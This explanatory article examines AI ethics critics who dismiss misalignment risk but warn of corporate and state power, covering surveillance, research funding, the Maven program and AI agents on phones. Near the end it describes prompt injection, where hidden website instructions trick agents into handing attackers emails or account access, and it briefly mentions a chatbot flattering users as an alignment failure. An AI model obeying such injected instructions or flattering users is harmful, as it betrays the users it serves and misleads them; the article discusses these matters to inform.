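# AI ethics critics who reject misalignment risk but warn of corporate power

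## Two ways to worry about AI and power

People who study the harms of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about where its dangers come from. Some fear that a very capable AI system could pursue aims nobody gave it, and that people could not stop it. Others reject that fear or set it aside, and see the danger in the companies and governments that own the technology. This second group includes Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute; Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington; and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group that Whittaker co-founded, holds a similar view. These critics call talk of extinction a distraction from harm that AI already does, and they warn that AI concentrates power.

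A well-known argument in AI safety connects rejecting misalignment risk with worrying about corporate power. If AI reliably obeys its owner, people have little reason to fear the AI itself but a lot to fear from whoever controls it. Gebru, Bender and Whittaker may not reason this way.

### Alignment, existential risk and the critics

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its designers or operators intend. A chatbot that flatters its users when the company wanted honest answers is a small failure of alignment. Misalignment risk is the risk of a larger failure, in which a capable AI system pursues aims nobody intended and people cannot stop it. A system with unintended aims that people can still correct is a faulty product, but it does not pose this risk.

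The word "alignment" doesn't specify whom the system should be aligned with. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural*, point out that an AI could follow individual or collective preferences, and stated wishes or real interests, and that these can differ. Software that screens tenants exactly as a landlord wants is aligned with the landlord who operates it, but the tenants may not consider it aligned. In the argument about obedient AI, "aligned" means aligned with the operator, so an aligned AI may or may not be good for anyone else.

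"Existential risk" also has two meanings. Safety researchers use it for human extinction, and many also include a permanent loss of humanity's control over its own future. Bristow and colleagues note that people in the ethics community use "existential" more broadly, for threats to the existence of a particular person or community.

Safety researchers work to prevent catastrophe from very capable AI, including loss of human control. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the field to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* then turned their worries into a technical agenda.

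The fairness and accountability tradition developed separately. Since the mid-2010s, its researchers and advocates have studied bias, harm and responsibility in automated systems already in use, such as face recognition or software that scores job applicants. Its two main conferences, FAccT and AIES, both began in 2018. Bristow and colleagues describe the stereotypical member of this tradition as someone who treats harm from AI as a symptom of prejudice and unequal social structures, holds developers responsible for what they build, and distrusts the industry's claims about its products. They warn that many real people do not fit this stereotype.

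From here on, "the critics" means people in the fairness and accountability tradition who reject or set aside misalignment risk and warn of concentrated power. Many of their colleagues take no public position on either question. Bristow and colleagues also describe what they consider a root disagreement between ethics and safety people. Safety researchers generally expect that, if the technology keeps developing, someone will eventually be able to build autonomous agents (AI systems that take many steps on their own to reach a goal) that no one can control. People on the ethics side generally think the chance of this in the foreseeable future is negligible or zero.

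### The easy-alignment argument

The argument that links obedient AI to dangerous owners runs in four steps:

1. AI becomes able to do most of the work that people do, including the work of officials and soldiers.
2. The AI does what its operators want.
3. Rulers and owners therefore no longer need other people's cooperation.
4. So a few people can take control, and keep it.

Much of the worry that AI will concentrate power comes from the fact that large undertakings have always needed many willing people. *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar's 2025 profile for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Workers can quit, leak information or strike, soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can deliberately lose a file, but an obedient AI workforce would do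 none of these things.

Governments also have a selfish reason to keep their citizens healthy and reasonably content, because citizens work and pay taxes. 80,000 Hours argues that this reason would disappear if AI companies supplied most government revenue. Governments would also find it easier to keep control, because people with no valuable labor to withhold cannot do much by striking, and a government run by AI systems could preserve a dictator's values after the dictator's death.

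This argument depends on the AI being obedient. 80,000 Hours notes that people who suspected their AI of being misaligned would be less willing to attempt a power grab with it, because the AI might turn on them. An AI that might disobey is therefore some protection against tyrants, though nobody should want to rely on it. The other steps are also open to doubt, since automation might stall, competition might spread capable AI among many actors, or existing laws might hold.

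The easy-alignment argument has two forms that are easy to confuse. The conditional form considers what would follow if someone solved alignment. *Alignment is not all you need*, for example, assumes that people have dealt with malfunctions, common misuse, alignment and global coordination, and still concludes that whoever controls the AI would form an oligarchy. Someone can accept this form of the argument without believing that alignment will be solved, and can be as frightened of misalignment as anybody. 80,000 Hours ranks AI takeover as its top problem and extreme power concentration among the most pressing ones. *All Watched Over* (2026), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, expresses a single worry that power will gather either in a few entities or in the AI itself.

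The confident form of the argument asserts, rather than supposes, that alignment is easy, and concludes that the main danger is what the operators do. Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose argue that alignment is easy in their essay *AI is easy to control*. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%, according to *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, a much more pessimistic reply. Such confidence usually rests on the powers that developers have over a model. They choose its training data and decide which behavior to reward. They can also alter its internals directly, or restore it to an earlier state and run the same test again. Employers have no comparable control over employees. If developers can control AI that well, the benefits of that control go to whoever can pay for the most AI.

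Safety researchers usually reply that choosing the training data is different from choosing what the model learns from it. A model can do well on every example for reasons its developers did not intend. If they are right, the confident form no longer shows that the owners are the main danger. The reply does not affect the conditional form, which never depended on alignment being easy.

There is a little evidence against the idea that believing AI is controllable leads people to worry about its owners. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed a survey to 1,090 people with a background in machine learning, of whom 111 replied. Their answers fell into two clusters, which Field calls "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent". Respondents in the first cluster tended to expect future AIs to be tools without goals of their own, and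 to think that people could simply switch off a misbehaving AI and that others overstate catastrophic risk. They also tended to want very advanced AI sooner.

The critics are far from sharing that view, and they are not calling for anyone to move faster. Field did not ask about concentrated power, and the sample was small and mostly academic, so the survey can't settle much. But it suggests that people who are confident in human control are often relaxed about AI in general. That confidence alone does not produce alarm about companies.

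### Two meanings of power concentration

Power concentration means a growing share of economic, political or coercive control in few hands. The phrase covers two quite different situations.

One worry is the dominance of markets and institutions. A handful of companies own the data centers, data and models that everybody else needs, so they can set prices, dictate terms to workers and suppliers, and pressure the people who write the rules. A police force or welfare agency that buys their systems gains power over the people it deals with. All of this can be legal, and market shares, contracts and lobbying records provide evidence of it.

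The other worry is that a small group could seize control of a government and no longer need anyone's consent. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* is about how a few people, or even one, could use advanced AI to do this. 80,000 Hours also includes slower economic routes to an equally extreme outcome, in which a small number of people make all the important decisions about the future.

The two worries differ greatly. 80,000 Hours concludes that power is still fairly widely spread because no company today earns as much as 1% of the world's income. That figure hardly reassures someone worried about dominance, since a company can earn far less and still run the cloud service that a country's hospitals depend on.

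A critic and a safety researcher could both say that AI concentrates power and still agree on very little, because their claims require different things to be true of AI. The critic may mean that three or four companies own the infrastructure, while the safety researcher may mean that a president might one day command an army without human soldiers. A coup carried out with AI requires systems that are both extremely capable and obedient, but corporate dominance doesn't require either quality. For example, a hiring filter that works badly still shifts power from applicants to employers as long as the applicants have no way to contest the result.

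The remedies also differ. People worried about dominance propose competition law, collective bargaining and limits on data collection. To prevent seizure, 80,000 Hours suggests training AI to follow the law, auditing models for secret loyalties to a person or small group, and tightening security inside AI companies. It also says that more government oversight of these companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for a government official to do so.

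The two situations are connected. Wealth buys political influence, which helps protect that wealth, and a company that dominated enough markets might end up with power close to that of a state. 80,000 Hours takes this possibility seriously, but a person can worry about market dominance without believing that it leads to state-like power.

### Why the critics are a puzzle

The critics deny misalignment risk and stress the power of AI's owners. Someone who accepted the confident form of the easy-alignment argument would do the same, but the critics may not accept it, since people can hold both views for other reasons.

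A critic might think that AI systems do not have aims, so there is nothing to align. This view removes misalignment risk, but it fits poorly with the argument's first step, in which AI takes over the work of officials and soldiers. Someone who doubts that AI can do that work cannot reach the conclusion through this argument. Another critic might think that power flows to the owners of AI whether or not the systems work as advertised. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as normal technology* treats "superintelligence" as an incoherent idea in its usual form, expects large economic effects to take decades, and envisages a world where control stays mainly with people and organizations. It starts from human control and does not assume that anyone has first brought a superhuman machine under control.

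One way to tell these positions apart is to imagine that AI turns out to be very hard to control. Anyone relying on the confident form would have to withdraw the claim that the owners are the main danger. An argument about who owns the data centers would be unaffected, and someone making it might also complain that the owners are selling something they cannot control.

### How far apart the two communities are

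The critics could also have picked up the argument from safety researchers. That would be more likely if the two communities worked together or read each other's work closely, and two recent studies measured how much they do.

Roytburg and Miller studied who writes papers with whom in AI safety and AI ethics. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and used a language model to remove false matches, which left 6,442 papers. They labelled a paper pure safety or pure ethics if all its keywords came from one list, and mixed otherwise; only 609 papers were mixed. They then mapped the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking those who had written together. Of these links, 83.1% joined authors of the same kind. Five or fewer links connected 16.9% of the pairs made up of one safety author and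 one ethics author, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels were random.

They also stress how few people connect the two sides. The best-connected 1% of authors are on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. When they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of that dependence on a few people is a feature of the whole network rather than of the divide. The separation is real but incomplete, since 51% of the authors in the network had a mixed record by keyword.

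Co-authorship data also misses researchers who read each other's work but never collaborate. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examines the content of 3,555 papers. The 1,775 ethics papers are everything from FAccT and AIES since 2018, and the 1,780 safety papers come from an earlier collection and from 35 labs and individual researchers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had an AI model, GPT-6 Luna, score each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it engaged with the other field, and again on how far it combined the two fields' concerns.

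They classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. Of the remaining 163, 72 discussed both sets of concerns but made few connections between them, 59 tried to connect them, and 32 attacked the other field. Of those 32, 26 were ethics papers. Three-quarters of the ethics papers never mentioned safety, while 60% of the safety papers never mentioned ethics.

The 95.4% figure is limited by how disengagement was measured. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe it as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scores can show only that engagement is missing. Someone measuring the error rate of a face recognition system, for example, has no particular reason to bring up loss of control. The scoring is also rough. When they checked 272 papers by hand, their agreement with the model was at first only moderate (0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Agreement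 rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores, so the second comparison was not quite independent.

Power is one point of disagreement where papers from the two fields overlap. One example is the debate over open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Safety papers are mostly about who might misuse such a model, while the concerns that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh trace to the ethics side are about who controls AI systems and who can afford to use them.

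Because the two groups have so little contact, the critics are less likely to have borrowed the easy-alignment argument from safety researchers, though they may have arrived at it themselves. Conference papers are also weak evidence on this question, because only 26 of the ethics papers directly challenge safety research, and neither study covers the essays, open letters and policy reports in which the critics have made most of their case.

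## 2016 to 2021: from biased systems to the companies that build them

The critics' concern with corporate power grew out of narrower work. In the mid-2010s, researchers in the fairness and accountability tradition mostly looked for errors, especially those that hurt some groups more than others. In 2016, one team showed that a popular tool for analyzing text completed the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". Findings like this suggested that bias was a defect engineers could repair with better data. By 2021, some researchers in this tradition were asking who owned the systems and who paid for the research.

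### *Gender Shades* and the companies' response

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. Gebru worked at Microsoft Research at the time.

They first checked two existing collections of test photographs and found that 79.6% of the people in one and 86.2% in the other had lighter skin. A high score on such a collection reveals little about how the software handles darker skin. So they built a new collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had many women, and their members' skin ranged from very light to very dark. A dermatologist settled each person's place on a six-point scale of skin type, and Buolamwini and Gebru counted the three darkest types as darker skin. All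 three products made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women:

| Error rate, spring 2017 | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The overall accuracy figures hid these differences. Microsoft's product was right about 93.7% of all the faces and IBM's about 87.9%, which a customer might have thought good enough. The European portraits were generally sharper than the African ones, so picture quality could have explained some of the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this by looking only at the South African members, whose portraits were of similar quality whatever their skin type. The pattern held, and all of Microsoft's errors in that group were on darker-skinned women.

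All three companies released new versions within seven months. When researchers repeated the test in August 2018, the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The gap between the best and worst groups had shrunk from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft and from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++, though IBM's was still 16.7. Amazon, which the first study had not examined, had an error rate of 31.4% for darker-skinned women, which suggests that public embarrassment had pushed the other three companies to improve.

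This was in one sense a success for the study of errors, but it left unclear what critics could still object to if the companies eliminated the remaining errors. Buolamwini and Gebru had defined accountability as reporting results for each group and working to close the gaps, and they set aside consent. They also noted that US police face recognition networks already included at least 117 million people. More accurate software would lead to fewer false accusations, but it would also make it easier for the police to pick a protester out of a crowd, so people whom the police already watch closely might reasonably prefer software that fails to recognize them.

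Making the software more accurate also raised a problem of consent, because it required training on more faces. IBM built a more varied collection from Flickr photographs of people who had never agreed to this use. Some scholars concluded that the technology should not be built. Seven of the humanities studies reviewed in *Fairness Across Fields* (2026) argue that some technologies, such as surveillance systems, cannot be made fair.

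The audit was still useful to campaigners. Civil rights groups and members of Congress cited it, and in June 2020, during protests over racism and policing, IBM left the face recognition market. Amazon paused sales to the police for a year, and Microsoft promised not to sell to them until there was a federal law. The companies made these decisions voluntarily and could reverse them. Buolamwini later named bias, discrimination and the concentration of power in technology companies as the most urgent risks from AI, in the Your Undivided Attention podcast interview *Why AI Bias Is Existential with Dr. Joy Buolamwini*.

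### Kalluri's question

In July 2020 the journal *Nature* published a short essay by Pratyusha Kalluri, an AI researcher at Stanford, whose title urged readers to ask how AI shifts power rather than whether it is good or fair. According to *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (2022), Kalluri argued that ethical work on AI has to improve the material conditions of the most marginalized people by moving power to them from the most powerful. A system can pass a fairness test without improving those conditions or shifting power.

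Suppose a welfare agency uses software to choose which claimants to investigate for fraud, and the software flags one ethnic group too often. Engineers correct it until it flags innocent people in every group at the same rate, which makes it fair by a common definition. The agency still knows far more about its claimants than it did before it used the software, and they still can't refuse the checks or see how the software chose them. Kalluri's question is about the balance of power between claimants and the agency, which a fairness test doesn't measure because it only compares claimants with one another.

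This means researchers need to find out who ordered the system, who owns the data and who can turn the system off, as well as its error rates. The idea caught on quickly among academics, and a research group at the Open University in Britain named itself after Kalluri's phrase.

Kalluri's question of how AI shifts power is much harder to answer than whether a system is biased. Anyone with the photographs can rerun *Gender Shades*, but researchers have no agreed way to measure power. A single product can also shift power in two directions. A free translation app helps a migrant deal with a landlord while making the company that owns it richer. Researchers can use Kalluri's standard to decide whose side to take, but not to work out the combined effect in cases like this.

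Nothing in the question requires AI to be especially capable, since bad fraud software can shift power just as a bad hiring filter can.

### Researchers against their employers

Many of the people making these arguments worked for the companies they were criticizing. Whittaker was at Google and Kate Crawford was at Microsoft Research when they founded the AI Now Institute at New York University in 2017, a year after organizing a symposium with the White House. The institute studied the social effects of AI, and its reports soon turned to the industry itself. In a report quoted in late 2019 by VentureBeat's *AI ethics is all about power*, AI Now described a growing gap between the people who profit from AI and those most likely to suffer from it. It blamed a lack of government regulation in an industry where a few companies held most of the power.

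In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter protesting Project Maven, a Pentagon program for which Google was supplying AI to detect objects in drone footage. Google then promised to let the contract end in 2019 and published AI principles that included a pledge not to create autonomous weapons. In November 2018 more than 20,000 employees walked out, mainly over a $90 million payout to an executive accused of sexual harassment. The organizers also named Maven among their grievances, VentureBeat reported. Whittaker, one of the organizers, later said that Google had retaliated against her, which the company denied. She left in 2019.

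The employees who signed the letter protesting Maven did not want Google to take part in war. Their protest had little to do with bias, and a more accurate detector would not have satisfied them. They won because Google depended on their labor. According to the easy-alignment argument, obedient AI would remove that kind of dependence.

Gebru complained about the AI field's lack of diversity in 2015 and co-founded the organization Black in AI in 2017, according to Stanford HAI's *Timnit Gebru* (2022). She then joined Google, where she and Margaret Mitchell led a team on AI ethics. In 2020 they worked with Bender and others to write the paper known as "Stochastic Parrots", about the dangers of ever larger language models. Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it. She set conditions for doing so and said that if Google didn't meet them,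 she would arrange a date to leave. In December 2020 Google ended her employment immediately. The company said it was accepting her resignation, but Gebru says it fired her.

Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, accusing her of moving confidential files out of the company. Mitchell had been searching her own messages for evidence of how managers had treated Gebru. In December 2021 Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which gets its funding from charitable foundations so that its researchers don't have to answer to a technology company.

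The two sides still disagree about Google's motives, but both accept that managers tried to keep the company's name off a critical paper about a technology it was building. Employers clearly have the power to suppress research, but they don't always use it. Gebru published damaging results about Microsoft's product in *Gender Shades* while Microsoft employed her, and the company improved the product.

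### The claim that companies captured the field

Companies that can silence researchers on their payroll may also influence researchers in universities. Whittaker (2021) makes the broadest version of this claim in *The Steep Cost of Capture*. She argues that the celebrated progress in AI since about 2010 came mainly from huge amounts of data and computing power rather than scientific breakthroughs. A few companies own those resources, so academics who want to work on modern AI depend on those companies, which gives the companies influence over what the public learns about AI. She compares this to the Cold War, when US military money shaped academic research and dissenters suffered for it.

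Whittaker probably gives the science too little credit. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was a real technical advance in 2017. But Google researchers invented it, and few universities could afford to train large models with it, so her point about dependence still holds.

Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, tried to measure the dependence. They compared technology companies with tobacco companies, which had paid for research in order to look responsible, influence universities and scientists, and find friendly experts. They searched the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for evidence of money from 14 large technology companies. "Any tie" in the table below includes research funding, support as a student or postdoc, and past employment. Many professors published too little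 information to be classified, so the table gives each share twice.

| Professors | Number | Direct funding, of known cases | Direct funding, of everyone | Any tie, of known cases | Any tie, of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 267 | 52% | 29% | 84% | 47% |
| Working on AI | 135 | 58% | 36% | 88% | 56% |
| At least one paper on AI ethics | 49 | 58% | 39% | 97% | 65% |

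The 97% figure covers only 33 people. It may also be too high, because a single line on a CV can prove a tie, but ruling one out requires a complete record. Professors who wrote about ethics were no more likely to have direct funding than AI professors in general. This looks more like an industry funding all kinds of AI research than a campaign to buy ethicists.

Abdalla and Abdalla also report that every workshop but one on ethics or fairness at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, from 2015 to 2019 had an organizer with a current or recent job at a large technology company. The exception had organizers from big banks. Google sponsored the FAccT conference in each of its first three years. They also cite leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research.

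Abdalla and Abdalla did not test whether funded professors reached different conclusions from unfunded ones. They say they can't prove any intention to manipulate, since the tobacco companies' intentions came out only through lawsuits. But they argue that money biases researchers whether or not anyone intends it to, as studies in other fields have found. They also admit that they chose the tobacco comparison partly for the gut reaction it provokes.

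### Counting values in influential papers

Another way to look for corporate influence is to read the research itself. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues selected 100 of the most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Half a dozen researchers read the papers line by line and recorded the qualities presented as desirable in more than 3,500 sentences.

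They found 59 such values. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, generalization (working well on new data or tasks) in 89% and efficiency in 84%. None of the papers mentioned justice, autonomy or respect for persons. Only 15% tried to justify how the work met a need of society, and 98% did not mention possible harm. The share of papers with an author from a company rose from 24% in 2008 and 2009 to 55% ten years later, and the share with an author from one of the largest technology companies rose from 13% to 47%.

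Birhane and colleagues argue that these technical values help to centralize power, and efficiency is their clearest example. Efficiency could mean making AI accessible to people with little computing power, but only 15% of the papers that valued efficiency valued using few resources. Many others presented it as a way to train bigger models on more data, which is most useful to those who already have the most computing power.

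This kind of coding takes a lot of judgment. Two people independently read 40% of the papers, and their agreement on which values a paper contained was only moderate (0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed more on whether it discussed harm (0.79). The headline number also changed between versions. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) quotes the 2021 draft's figure of 87% for performance. The coders, who included Kalluri and Ravit Dotan, also had views of their own. Dotan and Smitha Milli had already examined the political values behind the rise of deep learning in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019). The team published all its annotations, so readers can check them.

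A bigger problem is that the counts don't show a link between the values and the companies. At most four papers in the sample failed to mention performance, so nearly all the papers from 2008 and 2009 valued it too, when companies were less prominent. Corporate money is very unlikely to have created that preference, though it may have rewarded it. Birhane and colleagues write only that corporate influence is consistent with the values they found. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025), which used a different coding scheme, still left the link between values and funding for future work.

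### Before the public dispute over extinction

The critics were writing about concentrated power well before 2023, when open letters from AI researchers and executives made extinction a subject of public debate, so they can't have taken up the issue in response to those letters.

The critics had already heard warnings about runaway AI. VentureBeat contrasted Elon Musk's fears about future machines with the face recognition that China was already using to track and detain Uyghurs. In the same article, Ruha Benjamin, a Princeton professor who studies race and technology, complained that whether people expect technology to "save us or slay us," they are giving up their own power over it. So an early form of the claim that fears of runaway AI distract from present harms was circulating by 2019, along with an argument about power.

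The employees who protested against Maven assumed, without saying so, that the Pentagon would get software that did what the Pentagon wanted. Whittaker likewise treats AI as something that companies direct. If the critics extended this assumption to every future system, however capable, they would be relying on alignment being easy without having argued for it.

In 2018 the assumption was modest, since software that picks out vehicles in drone footage has no plans of its own. The critics' writing from these years rarely discusses machines that might have plans. Crawford came close to the subject in an interview with Karen Hao for MIT Technology Review, where she rejected the premise. Hao (2021), in *Stop talking about AI ethics. It's time to talk about power*, quotes her as saying that AI is neither artificial nor intelligent, and that the field went wrong by assuming computers are like human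 brains. Someone who believes this can reject misalignment risk without thinking that alignment is easy. Some of the critics' evidence also doesn't depend on any view of AI's nature. For example, Google could have blocked the "Stochastic Parrots" paper whether or not its engineers could control their language models.

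## Surveillance and state power: the argument from 2018 to 2026

The critics' argument about surveillance connects their worry about companies with an older worry about governments. In 2018, *Gender Shades* and the protests over Project Maven raised separate objections to face recognition and military AI. Over the following years, the critics argued more broadly that advertisers, AI developers and security services all want the same data about people.

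### How the argument runs

In *AI, Encryption, and the Sins of the 90s*, a speech to security researchers, Whittaker (2024) traces the problem to two decisions by the Clinton administration. In 1997 it endorsed advertising as the way to fund the commercial internet and set no limits on what companies could record about people. In 1999 it lifted most controls on strong encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. Privacy advocates celebrated, but companies decided where to use encryption. They quickly used it to protect payments, while large email providers left private messaging out of their standard service.

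Advertising rewarded the companies that knew the most about their customers, so companies built records more detailed than any that governments had or, in many cases, could legally collect. Governments then turned to the companies for data. Whittaker points to documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013, which describe how the US National Security Agency had worked since 2000 to get data through technology companies and, where it couldn't, to undermine encryption. She suspects that officials gave up control of encryption because they expected to get the data through the companies, though she admits she has no hard proof.

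Companies that already hold data and computing power are well placed to train AI models, and training gives them a reason to collect even more data. These companies and their customers, including police forces, welfare agencies and armies, use the models to sort, score and watch people. The people being watched lose privacy and, with it, bargaining power, as when the police know a protest group's plans in advance.

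The steps require very different things from AI:

| Step | What it requires of the AI |
|---|---|
| AI of this kind needs data about people | Nothing, since bad systems need data too |
| Companies that collect data for advertising are best placed to build it | Nothing |
| The systems identify and follow people | Reasonable accuracy |
| The systems score people, for example as fraud risks | Only that somebody acts on the score |
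| States buy the systems | Only that officials trust them |
| The people affected lose privacy and bargaining power | Very little, since people who think someone is watching may censor themselves |

Identifying and following people is the only step in the argument that requires AI to work well, and no step requires AI that could replace an official or a soldier. The argument does assume, as the Maven protesters did, that the systems broadly do what their buyers want.

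The step about advertising companies is the weakest. Google fits it, but OpenAI and Anthropic make models as strong as Google's and did not start out in advertising. They trained their early models largely on text from the public web. Both depend on bigger companies for computing power, which supports Whittaker's wider case about dependence, but this concerns ownership of data centers rather than surveillance. The step works better for systems that recognize faces or predict what people will buy.

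Whittaker's most vivid example of a company passing data to the state doesn't involve AI. Jessica Burgess, a mother in Nebraska, helped her daughter get an abortion. Meta gave the police their unencrypted Facebook messages, which became key evidence, and Burgess went to prison for two years. Signal, by contrast, tries to hold almost no user data. A federal grand jury demanded information about 37 phone numbers, asking only when each account was created and when it last connected, and Signal (2026) reported that it had data to hand over for only six.

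So the danger existed before modern AI, and a good privacy law would reduce it whatever happens to AI. AI mostly reduces the human labor that surveillance requires. Police officers had to read the Burgess messages themselves, which limits how many people they can investigate, but software can read everyone's messages.

### A study of computer vision

Kalluri, who had urged researchers to ask how AI shifts power, later worked with Birhane and others to find out how much of computer vision serves surveillance. This field develops software to interpret images and video. *Nature* published their study in 2025. An earlier version, *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023), had set out the methods and results.

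The researchers collected papers from 1990 to 2020 from CVPR, the leading computer vision conference, and linked more than 19,000 papers to more than 23,000 patents that cited them. Six people read a sample of 100 papers and 100 patents line by line, including the pictures, and recorded the most specific kind of human data that each one targeted. Half of the documents had more than one reader, and the readers settled disagreements by discussion.

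| Most specific target | Papers | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the body, such as faces | 35% | 27% |
| Whole bodies, such as people walking or shopping | 36% | 38% |
| Places where people live and work, such as homes, offices and roads | 18% | 16% |
| Other traces of people, such as their preferences | 1% | 5% |
| Unspecified images or "objects" | 9% | 13% |
| Only things other than people | 1% | 1% |

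By this count, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents dealt with data about people. Some of the others were worded vaguely and may have done so too. One paper on classifying objects never mentioned people in its text, but a figure listed "person" among the classes in tiny print. Myra Cheng, one of the researchers, argues in 404 Media's *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings* that calling people objects makes it easier to ignore what a method might do to them.

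To study change over time, the team searched all the patents for words that suggested surveillance and counted those with at least one. In the 1990s, half of the papers cited in patents had led to a surveillance patent. By the 2010s the share was 79%, and the number of such papers had grown more than fivefold. Much of that growth came from a general rise in patenting, since the number of papers cited in any patent had more than tripled. At 74% of the institutions with at least ten papers cited in patents, most of those papers had led to surveillance patents. The United States and China produced the most papers that led to surveillance patents.

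The word list is broad. It includes "hand", "office", "street", "man" and "pedestrian", so a patent for a car that brakes when someone steps into the road would count as surveillance. The team checked ten patents for each word and dropped unreliable words such as "store", which often referred to computer memory. But if patents grew longer over the decades, more of them would contain a listed word by chance, and the share counted as surveillance would rise even if their purposes had not changed. Kalluri and colleagues believe they undercounted, partly because they could search only the abstracts of some patents.

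They also define surveillance broadly, as gathering or attending to data that someone could connect to other people. Under a stricter standard that excludes the homes and roads and counts only bodies and body parts, 71% of the papers and 65% of the patents still qualify, so the finding that computer vision is mostly about people still holds.

The link to police and armies is much less certain. A patented invention may never become a product, and an inventor may cite a paper without needing it. Jathan Sadowski, whose commentary appeared alongside the study, went further and wrote that it revealed close ties between academic research and surveillance by armies, police and companies, according to Nature Asia. The patents show what companies hoped to sell, but not who bought it or whether it worked.

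### Agents and encrypted messages

Whittaker's recent warnings are about AI agents. To arrange a dinner with friends, an agent has to check the user's calendar, read the friends' messages, book a table, pay by card and send everyone the details. Each task requires access to a different app, and an agent that had to ask for permission one app at a time would be much less useful.

Signal uses end-to-end encryption. The sender's phone scrambles each message and only the recipient's phone can unscramble it, so neither Signal nor anyone tapping the network can read it. But the message appears on the recipient's screen as ordinary text, and an AI agent built into the phone's operating system can read it there. The encryption still works, but it no longer protects much. If the agent sends the text to its maker's servers for processing, the copy there can be stolen or subpoenaed. One person's agent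 can also expose the messages of everyone else in a group chat, including people who would never use an agent themselves.

In November 2025 Whittaker said that this access "nullifies our reason for being" (Nolan, 2025, *Signal's president warns AI agents are a threat to the internet's security*). She called it a threat to anyone who builds apps, and said companies were rushing out products past their own security teams because investors were nervous about AI spending. By June 2026 she was describing agents such as Microsoft's Copilot as a backdoor (Constantin, 2026, *Signal's Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots 'are not your friends'*). The word usually means a secret way in. Users often switch these features on themselves, but their friends don't, so the word is fair from the friends' point of view.

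Signal has responded by hiding its chats. It first blocked Recall, a Windows feature that records the screen every few seconds, so that Recall gets a blank image when it tries to capture a Signal chat (SecurityWeek, *Signal Adds Screenshot-Blocker to Thwart ‘Windows Recall’*). In November 2026, after Google and Apple released AI features that can read the screen, Signal added protection against agents to its phone apps, on by default. Klosowski (2026), in *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*, welcomes this as a useful barrier. It protects only Signal's chats, so other apps would need their own defenses.

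Part of the case made by Whittaker, one of the best-known critics, depends on AI agents being hard to control, which is the opposite of what the easy-alignment argument would lead one to expect. Nolan describes prompt injection, in which a malicious website hides instructions that trick an agent into giving an attacker emails or access to accounts. The attack would fail if agents reliably obeyed their users. The danger still comes from a human attacker rather than from any aim of the agent's own, so it isn't misalignment risk.

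The rest of her case would still hold if engineers fixed prompt injection. An agent that did exactly what its user wanted would still need to read the messages, and people would probably give a reliable agent more access. Technical choices such as processing everything on the phone could help, and Meta says its assistant can't read messages unless a user sends them to it. Whittaker doubts that the convenience is worth the risk and wants people to refuse the trade. She told Nolan that nobody wants AI in a messaging app, but Nolan reports some interest in translation and summaries, and people may well accept the risk to get them.

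### Maven and the Minab school strike

The US military kept Maven after Google left the program. Palantir, which sells data analysis software to governments and businesses, now supplies a version that combines intelligence and helps officers choose targets. On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

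On that first day two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) notes that a United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. At least 123 of the dead were children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). That newsletter is hostile to the Trump administration and summarizes a Bloomberg investigation.

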